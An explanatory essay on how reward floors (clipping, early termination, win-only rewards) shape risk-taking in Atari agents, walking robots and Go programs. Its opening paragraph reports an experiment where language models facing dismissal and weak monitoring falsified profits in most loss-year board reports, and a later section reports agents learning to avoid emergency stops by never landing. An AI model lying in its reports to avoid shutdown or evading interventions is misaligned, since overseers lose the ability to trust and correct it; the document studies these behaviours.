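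An agent that wants to survive may also protect itself in ways that these models leave out. In an experiment in *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models managed a company's financial files and reported its results to the board. The researchers told them in the prompt that they would lose the job if the company made losses several years in a row, and that they might not be fully monitored. Each of the four models went through five years of accounts five times. All the reports were accurate in the two profitable years, but in the last of the three loss-making years, 14 of the 20 reports showed a false profit.

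These agents had no budget to lose and could not choose a risky investment. The threat of dismissal gave them a reason to protect their future, but they could do that by lying. In the coin game, an agent cannot change the record of how much money it has, so it can survive only by choosing the safe coin.

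## Atari agents trained on clipped scores

The agents in the last section had a floor because their money could run out. Other agents have one because their designers changed the scores they learn from. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind introduced in 2013 and published in *Nature* in 2015. DQN learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and DeepMind wanted one program with the same settings to work for all of them.

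Atari games award points on very different scales. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, a player in Pong never gains or loses more than 1 point at a time, whereas eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. DQN learns by adjusting a neural network after each error in its predictions, and larger rewards produce larger errors. Doubling the rewards quadruples the adjustments to the network's lower layers, so a setting that works for one game can wreck learning in another. Across nearly all the games, the typical size of these adjustments varied by a factor of more than a million. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which reduced the factor to just under 10,000.

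### What clipping does to risk

Clipping puts a floor under each step's loss and a cap on each step's gain. The two have opposite effects on an agent's attitude to risk:

| Choice | True average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 0.5 for certain | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% chance of losing 20 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Gain 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of gaining 20 | 2 | 0.1 |

The agent prefers a 10% chance of losing 20 points to a certain loss of 0.5, although the gamble loses four times as much on average. The floor removes 19 of the 20 points lost, so the average shortfall below it is 1.9 points. The cap also removes 19 of the 20 points gained, so the agent turns down a gamble worth twice as much on average as the certain gain. Atari scores are whole numbers, so no Atari agent faces a loss of 0.5, but a choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 20% chance of losing 20 would pose the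 same problem.

When every reward is a whole number, a clipped agent in effect counts how often it gains and loses points, but not how many. It would accept a bet that wins 1 with probability 60% and otherwise loses 20, because the clipped average is +0.2, although the true average is −7.4. It would refuse the opposite bet, which loses 1 with probability 60% and otherwise wins 20. Researchers judge these agents by their full scores, so the part of a loss that clipping hides from the agent still lowers its results.

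Clipping limits the loss on each step to one point, but losses still add up over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the clipped return cannot fall below −100, and it reaches −100 only if the agent loses at least a point on every step forever. An agent that has already lost heavily therefore has about as much left to lose as before. Clipping can make the agent accept bad bets, but the agent accepts them whether it is ahead or behind, so this is not gambling for resurrection.

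### Removing the clip

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn without clipping. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running estimates of the average and spread of the returns the network is trying to predict, and uses them to rescale those targets to a standard size. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its existing predictions stay the same. The agent then learns from the full rewards without making huge adjustments to its network.

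The researchers trained two versions of an improved DQN agent on 57 games, one with clipping and one with Pop-Art instead. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 games. After adjusting for how well a human and a random player did in each game, Pop-Art's median improvement was 0.4% and its mean improvement was 34%. Large gains in games such as Centipede and Gopher raised the mean, while scores in others, such as Video Pinball and Star Gunner, fell sharply.

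In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued a ghost no more than a pellet. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, and the average score rose from about 2,700 to 5,000. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved, yet it averaged about 8,300 points against the Pop-Art agent's 4,900. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping made the agent prefer steady small gains, which happened to earn more points over a longer period.

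Both examples concern the cap on gains. The Pop-Art agent could recognise a large reward, which made it do better in one game and worse in the other. Neither result shows what happens when an agent can recognise a large loss.

### How many Atari games have large losses

There doesn't seem to be a published count of Atari games with large negative rewards, but the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues report give a rough idea. A player pressing buttons at random finishes below zero in eight of the 57 games:

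| Game | Random player | Clipped agent | Pop-Art agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −5.5 | −11.5 |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ice Hockey | −11.2 | −2.7 | −4.1 |
| Pitfall | −229.4 | −29.9 | −2.6 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −9,022 | −13,585 |
| Surround | −10.0 | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −22.8 | 12.1 |

Other games may also deduct points but award more than they deduct. Still, six of these eight are contests against an opponent, in which a player loses one or a few points at a time. The floor hardly matters in these contests, and in Pong it has no effect. The Pop-Art agent did better in four of the eight games and worse in four. Some of these differences must have other causes, because the experiment also removed a limit on the size of the prediction errors.

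The two remaining games are Pitfall and Skiing. In Pitfall, the Pop-Art agent lost fewer points than the agent trained on clipped scores, as one would expect if clipping had hidden how serious some mistakes were. But both agents ended close to zero in a game where the human tester scored about 6,500, so the difference is weak evidence.

*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) lists Skiing, which has large negative rewards at every step, among the games that clipping can make impossible to solve. If every reward is below −1, an agent trained on rewards clipped at −1 receives exactly −1 per step however it skis, and can improve its score only by finishing in fewer steps. This differs from accepting a gamble because every reward is below the floor, so the agent cannot distinguish a bad step from a terrible one.

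Yet the Pop-Art agent, which could distinguish them, scored worse. It may have needed more training than the 200 million frames van Hasselt and colleagues gave it. Networks usually start by predicting values near zero, and Schaul and colleagues found that one of their agents needed 500 million frames of Skiing before its predictions were accurate on average. When they started the network's predictions at a more realistic value, their agent passed human level in under two billion frames.

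The largest single loss occurs in Asterix, where the six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues note that the best policy is to stop scoring just before this happens. A clipped agent would have no reason to stop, because clipping reduces the loss to 1, which it would regain the next time it scored. The agents in the 57-game experiment never faced this choice, since their average scores in Asterix were below 20,000. Learning from the full loss can also cause problems. Schaul and colleagues found that a Pop-Art agent's performance in Asterix collapsed repeatedly as such outliers changed its scale, while their own method, which sets the scale from everything the agent has seen, remained stable.

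The 57-game experiment is therefore mainly evidence about caps. Clipping often did little harm because, as Schaul and colleagues observe, collecting many rewards of any size is a good way to play many Atari games. Large losses may be more common for an agent managing money or machinery than they were in these games.

### What replaced clipping

DQN is now mostly of historical interest, and later agents can learn from unclipped scores. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained single agents to play all 57 Atari games. Without Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 60% of the human level with clipping and 0.3% without it. With Pop-Art, the median was 111% with clipping and 107% without it, so clipping was no longer necessary.

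Another method compresses the agent's estimates of its return. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, report that it had become the dominant way to handle full rewards in Atari, and that Agent57, then the leading Atari agent, used it. The method replaces a return x with

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx,

where ε is a small positive number. Large losses still count for more than small ones, so there is no floor, but each extra point counts for less. Ignoring the last term, a loss of 1 counts as 0.41, a loss of 20 as 3.6 and a loss of 1,000 as 31.

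This leaves a milder version of the same distortion. If nothing else follows, a 10% chance of losing 20 counts as a loss of 0.36, so the agent still prefers it to a certain loss of 1, although its average loss is twice as large. But a 10% chance of losing 1,000 counts as a loss of 3.1, so the agent prefers the certain loss. A clipped agent would treat the two gambles as equally bad.

Dann and Thangarajah's method keeps every number used to train the network between −1 and 1 without discarding any part of a loss. It divides each reward among components worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A loss of 20 fills the first four components, which account for 15, and 5/16 of the next, which is worth 16. The network learns to predict each component separately, and the agent multiplies each prediction by its component's value and adds up the results. With 21 components, the method covers gains and losses of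 up to a million.

Some researchers still prefer the simpler approach. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes Atari agents that learn from rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but it reports their unclipped scores.

### Scores that favour gains over losses

Clipping in Atari treats gains and losses alike. For another set of tasks, DeepMind deliberately made losses count for less. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, trained agents on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world where agents find their way through mazes, collect objects and play laser tag. They replaced each reward r with

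0.3 × min(tanh(r), 0) + 5 × max(tanh(r), 0),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Gains therefore count for up to 5 and losses for at most 0.3. Hessel and colleagues later used the same scaling but printed the first number as −0.3, which would reward the agent for losing points. This is presumably a misprint, since they credit the formula to the IMPALA paper, where the sign is positive.

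Suppose an agent can bet 1 point and win 1 with probability p. The tanh function shrinks both outcomes equally, so the bet breaks even when 5p = 0.3(1 − p), or

p = 0.3/5.3 ≈ 5.7%.

At that probability, the bet loses 0.89 points on average. An agent with unaltered rewards would need a 50% chance of winning.

Most of this comes from the different weights on gains and losses, which make the payoff bend upward at zero. The agent gives losses only 6% of the weight it gives gains, so it resembles a hedge fund manager who takes a share of the profits and almost none of the losses. The floor adds to the effect when losses are large. If the agent can win 1 or lose 1,000, it accepts the bet whenever the chance of winning is above 7.3%.

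The designers called this scaling "optimistic", and according to Hessel and colleagues its purpose was to encourage exploration. A new agent makes many mistakes, and if the penalties are too large it may stop trying before it finds out what works. Suppose some objects are worth +1 and others −1, and only 10% of the objects a new agent picks up are good. With ordinary rewards it loses 0.8 per object on average, so it may learn to avoid all of them. With the lopsided scaling it gains 0.18 per object on average, so it keeps collecting and has a chance to learn which objects are good.

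The drawback is that a trained agent still has the same incentives as a beginner. It would pick up an object even after learning that the object had a 90% chance of being bad. The published results don't show how much the scaling helped or harmed, because every agent that Espeholt and colleagues compared on the 30 tasks used it. In separate experiments on five individual DeepMind Lab tasks, they clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 instead.

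### Ending the episode at each lost life

Many Atari games give the player several lives. Researchers often end the training episode as soon as the agent loses one, even though the game continues. Hessel and colleagues list this among the settings that have been standard since DQN. Ending the episode this way makes the agent more cautious, because losing a life now means losing its continuation value, the reward it could expect from playing on.

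Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted reward is about 10. If it loses a life and the game continues, it soon earns points at the same rate again, so it still expects about 10. If each life lasts around 500 steps, the rewards it will miss by having one life fewer are so far away that their discounted value is less than 0.1. The agent would therefore accept an even chance of losing a life to gain a single point. If losing a life ends the episode, the same risk reduces its expected discounted reward by 5, so it refuses.

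Ending the episode when the agent loses a life makes up for its short horizon, but can make it too cautious. The agent never sees what happens after it loses a life, so it cannot learn that giving one up is sometimes worthwhile, such as to reach a richer part of the game. The method also relies on future rewards being positive, as they are in most Atari games.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) treats both this setting and reward clipping as rules of thumb devised for Atari. The paper's agents ignored the number of lives, used Pop-Art instead of clipping and learned their own discount factor. They remained competitive across the Atari games, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show the effect of ignoring lives alone.

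## Robots whose episodes end when they fail

Many walking robots first practise in a simulator, where falls do no damage. When the robot falls, the training program usually ends the episode and starts a new one. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical rule for four-legged robots, which ends the episode with a low reward when the body or a knee touches the ground.

Researchers end an episode when the robot falls mainly to save time. Data from a robot lying on its back is of little use if a good policy never puts it there. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, tested early termination on a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid. Two learning algorithms taught all three to move forward when a fall ended the episode, but neither succeeded when the episode continued.

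### Punishment or escape

Termination also changes the agent's incentives. If the expected reward from continuing is positive, termination punishes the agent by cutting that reward off, so the agent learns to avoid failure. If the expected reward is negative, termination benefits the agent by limiting its losses.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two simple environments that show both effects. In each, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible, while every reward is −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

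Freire and colleagues used the pair to test imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. Many such programs infer a reward for each state but wrongly fix the value of the final state at zero. If the inferred rewards are all positive, the agent prolongs its episodes, and if they are all negative, it cuts them short, whatever the expert did. Of three implementations of one popular method, two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. A robot trained with one of the first two might stay on its feet because of this bias, even if it learned little from the demonstrations.

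Ordinary robot training can have the same problem. The reward is often the robot's forward speed minus a small cost for effort. A beginner that thrashes about without getting anywhere loses points on every step, so it would do best to fall over immediately. Designers often prevent this with an "alive bonus", a fixed reward for every step before termination. If the bonus is b, the discount factor is γ and the episode terminates after T steps, the bonuses add up to

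b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T × b/(1 − γ).

The first term on the right is the same whatever the agent does. The second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ), which the agent receives when the episode terminates. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 100 for falling. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed the bonus from their test tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* because it would have rewarded the robots for safety before the researchers added any penalty of their own.

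### A leap that pays because a crash is free

Termination can also make an agent gamble. Suppose a damaged robot has to return to its base. Limping home gives a reward of −30. The robot can instead try to leap across a gap, with a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the reward is 10. If it fails, the robot crashes and the episode ends with a reward of 0. The average reward for leaping is 2, so the agent leaps.

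If the robot's owner really loses 100 in a crash, the leap is worth −78 to the owner, 48 less than limping home. The expected shortfall below the floor is 80, because the agent has an 80% chance of escaping a loss of 100.

A penalty for crashing lowers the floor. With a penalty of P, the leap is worth 2 − 0.8P to the agent, which falls below −30 once P exceeds 40.

| Penalty for crashing | Limp home | Leap | Crash on purpose |
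|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 | −30 | −26 | −35 |
| 40 | −30 | −30 | −40 |
| 100 | −30 | −78 | −100 |

Without a penalty, most of the leap's appeal comes from ending the episode. Crashing on purpose is 30 points better than limping home, and the chance of a successful leap adds only 2. With a penalty of 35, limping home is better than crashing on purpose, but the agent still leaps. A penalty that stops an agent from crashing on purpose can therefore be too small to stop it from gambling.

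Here too, the agent's choice depends on whether the continuation value is positive or negative. If the agent gained 30 points on the journey home instead of losing 30, it would refuse the leap even without a penalty.

The same calculation works for any choice between a risky action and a safer one. Let G be how much more the risky action earns on average before any penalty, and let Δ be how much more likely it is to end in a crash. If both crashes would happen at about the same time, the agent avoids the risky action when

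P > G/Δ.

For the leap, G is 32 and Δ is 0.8, which gives 40.

### How large the penalty must be

Designers rarely know G and Δ for every action a robot might take. Thomas and colleagues derive one penalty that works for every action, provided that each action has only one possible result. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as lying on the ground. Other states make failure inevitable although they are not unsafe themselves, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure follows within H steps of entering such a state, and that every reward lies between r_min and r_max.

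After an unsafe action, the best the agent can hope for is the highest reward for H steps, followed by the penalty. After a safe action, the worst that can happen is the lowest reward forever. The unsafe action is therefore always worse if

r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − γ^H × P < r_min/(1 − γ).

Rearranging gives

(1 − γ)P > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Thomas and colleagues write the bound for the quantity on the left, because they charge the agent a fixed amount on every step after failure, forever. Dividing that charge by 1 − γ turns it into a single penalty at the moment of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is:

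| Steps until failure (H) | Charge per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 100 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 500 | 303 | 30,300 |

The penalty is about 100 even when failure is immediate, because failing has to be worse than receiving the lowest reward forever. The penalty grows with H because the agent discounts a distant failure and may collect high rewards in the meantime.

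Thomas and colleagues used H = 10 in their experiments. Their algorithm learns to predict a robot's movements ten steps ahead, so it can predict some falls before they happen. It recalculates the penalty as it receives new rewards. On four simulated robots, it earned at least as much reward as earlier safety methods, with a fraction of the failures. A similar algorithm without the penalty learned about as efficiently but failed more often, so the predictions alone did not account for the reduction in failures. Larger penalties reduced failures further but slowed learning.

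The bound does not cover the leap, which only sometimes succeeds. Even careful walking may carry a small risk of a fall, so the penalty makes both the safe and the risky action less attractive, and it favours the safe one only in proportion to the difference in risk. If the leap still earned 32 more than limping but crashed only 1 percentage point more often, the penalty would have to exceed 3,200 for limping to be the better choice. As the difference in risk shrinks towards zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

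Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, which they did not test. They call an action unsafe if, whatever the agent does next, it will eventually fail with probability at least p. They also assume that after an unsafe action it fails within H steps with probability at least q. The per-step penalty C must then make the term (qγ^H − p) × C large enough. But they also say that q cannot exceed p, which makes the term negative. Raising the penalty therefore makes the condition harder to meet, so the sketch does not provide a sufficient penalty.

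Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include randomness in the formula itself. They study tasks without discounting that always end eventually, and propose a penalty of

(r_max − r_min) × D/K.

D is the longest average time that any policy takes to end the episode. K, called controllability, is roughly the smallest difference a change of policy can make to the chance of finishing safely. The formula resembles G/Δ with worst-case values for G and Δ, since no policy can gain more than the full range of rewards on every step. As outcomes become more random, K approaches zero and the penalty grows.

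This penalty can be larger than necessary, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the smallest sufficient one. For the leap, the rewards range from −30 to 10, either choice takes one step and K is 0.8. The formula therefore gives a penalty of 50, but any penalty above 40 would be enough.

Calculating D and K exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves. In practice, whenever the agent fails, it receives a penalty equal to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. This estimate treats K as 1, but it can still rise as failures lower the agent's value estimates. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava and some of its moves were replaced by random ones. The agent learned a larger penalty when random moves were more common. Agents trained with fixed penalties ended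 up in the lava when the penalty was too small and learned more slowly when it was large.

### Ending the episode when a robot breaks a rule

Designers can also use termination to enforce rules, such as a limit on the force a motor applies. Sun and colleagues end the episode at the first violation and give the agent a low final reward. They prove that in tasks without randomness, if this reward is low enough, the best policy is also the best of those that obey the rules.

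Sun and colleagues tested the idea in mazes with lava, where an agent had 32 steps to find a target. It lost 0.1 points on each step away from the target and earned 30 on each step there. Touching lava ended the episode with a reward of −10. An agent that never found the target would lose at most 3.2 points, so it could not do better by ending the episode early in the lava. Their method succeeded in all ten runs on an easy maze and in eight of ten on a hard one. The best of three other methods succeeded four times on the easy maze and twice on the hard one.

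Ending the episode at every mistake keeps the agent near its starting point, so it learns little about the rest of the maze. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their agent a memory of its recent steps, which also contributed to this success by helping it cope with unfamiliar places. They describe a case where their approach fails, in which the rules allow the agent to cross a barrier once and the target is on the other side. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do beyond the barrier, much as an Atari agent whose episode ends when it loses a life never sees what follows.

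Strict termination can fail completely when there are many constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 with more than 60 constraints on its joints, feet and posture. When any violation ended the episode, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint before it can earn a reward.

CaT (Constraints as Terminations) makes the punishment depend on the size of the violation. Each constraint has a maximum termination probability, which is multiplied by the size of the violation as a fraction of the largest violations in recent training. The simulation doesn't have to stop, because the program can reduce the value of all later rewards by the same percentage. If the maximum is 25% and a violation is half as large as the recent worst, the agent loses 12.5% of its future reward. An agent with a future worth 80 loses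 10.

If the future were worth −80, the same violation would gain the agent 10. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative, and note that designers can meet this condition by adding a constant to any reward that has a lower limit. The constant acts as an alive bonus, however, so its size also determines how strongly the agent avoids termination.

In the main version of CaT, collisions of the body or knees and excessive foot forces had a maximum probability of 100%. For other constraints, the maximum rose from 5% to 25% during training, so the robot could make mistakes early on and recover from them. The researchers compared four methods on flat ground in simulation:

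| Method | Total reward | Time above the motor force limit |
|---|---|---|
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with a 100% maximum for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, an earlier method that penalises violations | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

They then tested the trained policies on the real robot, with 40 trials on each of four obstacles. When the robot was rewarded for moving at the commanded speed, it succeeded in 79% of trials overall but only 42.5% on stairs it had to climb sideways, which it often didn't try to climb. In another version, failing to keep to the commanded speed also counted as a violation, so the robot could no longer avoid violations by standing still. Success rose to 85% on the sideways stairs and 91% overall, but the robot exceeded its motor force limit 1.7% of the time instead of 0.5%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the second version explored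 unsafe movements more during training.

### When a person ends the episode

Sometimes a person decides when the episode ends, as when a passenger takes over from a self-driving car. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer whose annoyance c builds up over time. On each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

1/(1 + e^(b − c)),

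where b represents the observer's patience. If b is 5, the probability is 0.7% while the observer has no complaints and 50% once c reaches 5. The agent cannot see c and has to infer it from when the observer intervenes. Every reward is between 0 and 1, so termination never lets the agent escape a loss.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested several agents in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, the observer disliked the car collecting coins. In another, five people watched recordings and stopped them whenever they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers then trained a model on these decisions to act as the observer.

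| Agent | Reward, coin version | Reward, human version |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores termination | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Receives a fixed penalty for termination | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learns to predict annoyance | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Predicts annoyance and pays for it on every step | 6.0 | 11.8 |

A fixed penalty helped less than learning what annoyed the observer, perhaps because the penalty arrives only at the end, when it is hard to tell which earlier manoeuvres caused it. The scores measure driving reward, not the passenger's comfort, so a high score could come from overtaking quickly as well as from avoiding complaints.

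An agent that learns to avoid termination can also become useless. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied robots that learn from emergency stops. Training starts with a policy that partly works and adjusts it so that the supervisor stops the robot less often, while keeping the policy close to the original. In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, the researchers removed the penalty for being stopped, so the policy should not have changed. But the program treated each stop as termination, so the agent lost all its later reward. The policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at landing collapsed.

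A policy can avoid being stopped without completing its task. In another experiment, the supervisor intervened when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to do so by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues recommend treating an emergency stop as truncation, so that the agent still counts the future it could have had. The value that the agent learns for a step then changes from −e to

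−e + γV(s′),

where e is 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that value is 50 and the discount factor is 0.99. A step without an intervention is worth 49.5. With an intervention, it is worth −1 under termination and 48.5 under truncation, so the cost of being stopped falls from 50.5 to 1.

With truncation, the method that stayed close to the original policy landed successfully 99% of the time, compared with 62% for one that only avoided interventions. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the success rates were 99% and 1%. These results show the benefit of staying close to the original policy but do not isolate the effect of truncation. The supervisor in all these experiments was a program, and real people may intervene less predictably.

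Truncation makes sense for an emergency stop, because the robot could have carried on, but it would be a mistake after a real crash. The agent would count future rewards that a wrecked robot could never earn. The explicit penalty would then seem to be the only loss from crashing, and a risky leap might become attractive again.

### Gambling or leaving early

The clearest sign of risk-taking comes from another experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues. A simulated robot earned rewards for approaching and reaching a series of goals, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three standard algorithms learned what the researchers call "risky policies", which earned high rewards in short episodes that often ended in collisions. The version with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned less.

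These robots earned rewards as they moved towards their goals, so they had little reason to end the episode on purpose. But the collisions may not have been deliberate gambles either. Two of the three algorithms were set to keep collisions at zero and still failed, so at least some of the collisions probably came from imperfect learning. The experiment also didn't give the robots a safe way to end the episode. Including one would have helped show whether they were gambling or leaving early.

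None of the other experiments separates the two motives. Thomas and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, mainly report rewards and safety violations, which do not show why an agent failed. Freire and colleagues test the two behaviours in different environments. Alongside the EarlyTerm pair, they include a task whose shortcut is equally likely to earn 1 or lose 100. The agent bears the full loss, so it has no reward floor to exploit.

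A better test would be to vary the penalty in the damaged robot example. With a penalty of 35, crashing on purpose is worse than limping home, so an agent that leaps isn't leaping just to end the episode. With a penalty of 45, the leap is worth −34 and the agent should limp home. If it leapt at 35 but limped home at 45, the limit on its losses would be the most likely explanation for the gamble.

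## Go programs that count only wins and losses

The reward floors in Atari and robot training came from designers' choices, whereas the floor in Go comes from the rules of the game. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually a 19-by-19 grid, and at the end each scores a point for every position they occupy or surround. The second player also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. Whoever has more points wins, and a loss by half a point counts the same as a loss by 50.

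AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a top professional, learned only from whether it won or lost. With a komi of 7.5 nobody can win by less than half a point, so this reward is equivalent to clipping the final margin to between −0.5 and 0.5. Clipping the total for a whole game, unlike clipping each step's reward as in Atari, affects a program differently depending on whether it is ahead or behind. When it is losing, falling further behind reduces its expected reward by almost nothing, and when it is winning, extending its lead adds almost nothing.

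### Long shots when behind, safety when ahead

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves, first in a game it is losing and then in a game it is winning.

| Position | Move | Possible results | Average margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Defend | Lose by 2.5 (95%) or win by 0.5 (5%) | −2.35 | 5% |
| Behind | Invade | Lose by 40.5 (80%) or win by 10.5 (20%) | −30.3 | 20% |
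| Ahead | Defend | Win by 1.5 (90%) or lose by 1.5 (10%) | +1.2 | 90% |
| Ahead | Attack | Win by 10.5 (80%) or lose by 10.5 (20%) | +6.3 | 80% |

A program that counts only wins will invade when it is behind, giving up 28 points on average, and defend when it is ahead, giving up 5. The bottom two rows adapt an example from a Go website. Irpan, an AI researcher who wrote about AlphaGo's 2016 match as it happened, discusses the example and adds that AlphaGo doesn't weigh the larger margin against the smaller risk, because it compares only the chances of winning, 90% and 80%.

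Points still matter during the game, because a player who is further behind usually has less chance of catching up. Once the game ends, the size of the win or loss makes no difference.

AlphaGo often gave up points when it was ahead. In its fifth game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, it chose a solid move when it estimated its chance of winning at about 85%. *Challenge Match* (Fan 2016), DeepMind's own commentary, reports that the estimate had reached 92% by move 144, although the lead was small. A leading program gives up some points to make its win safer. It may lose others because several moves can all win almost every time, and a program that counts only wins and losses doesn't favor the one that scores most.

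Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, measured the effect on a small nine-by-nine board. Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's successor, won all 200 of its games against a weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs judged a random 20 of these games without knowing which program had played them. Leela Zero won the 20 games by an average of 6.3 points and made inferior moves in nine of them. SAI, a program set to aim for more points, won 194 of its 200 games. Across 20 of its wins, its average margin was 16 points, and it made inferior moves in only two. Its six losses probably weren't caused by aiming for points, because SAI's networks won about as often against this opponent when they counted only wins.

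### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played its fourth game against Lee on 13 March 2016, having already won the match by winning the first three. It chose its moves by combining two neural networks with a search. The policy network suggested plausible moves, the value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the search tried out sequences of moves and replies.

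AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee then played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones that the commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, tweeted that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", as quoted in NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo then made a series of poor moves. Even Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go, could see that one of them was awful. AlphaGo's position improved somewhat late in the game, but it resigned after move 180.

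The mistake at move 79 was not a gamble, because AlphaGo estimated that it was well ahead, and a program that is ahead gains nothing from long shots. A more likely cause is that its search had explored Lee's previous move, a wedge, too little. A post in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* reports Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had put the chance of the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000. The wedge may not have been sound. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional who had praised the move during the game, decided the next day that it didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that a later program, KataGo, would have kept a comfortable lead.

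The moves after 87 are harder to classify. AlphaGo now had a low estimate of its chances, so its reward favored long shots. But a long shot is sensible only if it improves the chance of beating the actual opponent. Mile Gu, an academic quoted by 9to5Google at the time, suggested that a losing program tends to choose moves that turn the game around unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point. If a threat has ten plausible replies and only one refutes it, a search that spreads its trials evenly over the ten will rate the threat highly, even if the right reply is obvious to any professional.

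Irpan trusts this explanation most, partly because weaker programs with the same kind of search had collapsed in the same way. Irpan had also seen it in a tic-tac-toe program. When its opponent had two ways to complete a row, the program blocked neither and started its own row, which could succeed only if the opponent overlooked both. Against Lee, each failed threat left AlphaGo in a worse position, with more than half the game still to play. AlphaGo later won back part of Lee's lead, so what it lost through those threats might have mattered. On this account, AlphaGo tried long shots because of the reward floor, but a fault in its search made it pick such bad ones.

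Irpan calls all such explanations guesswork, and the day after the game DeepMind's team was still trying to work out what had gone wrong. Fan Hui, the professional who wrote DeepMind's commentary, later described AlphaGo as "confused" in that game. He contrasts it with game five, when AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Its estimated chance of winning barely changed, and ten moves later it was above 70%. The steady estimate shows that the program had already accounted for the loss, but not that its judgment was right, since its estimate had also been high at move 79 of game four.

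### Why programs don't simply maximise the margin

Rewarding the program for its margin in points would remove the floor, but the program would then lose games it could have won. Suppose one move is certain to win by half a point, and another has a 10% chance of winning by 60.5 points and otherwise loses by 5.5. The second move has the higher average margin, at +1.1 points, so the program would play it and lose nine times out of ten.

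*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same program, makes this objection. The search averages its estimates over many positions, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain narrow one. The later paper adds that training may become unstable because a single point can change the winner.

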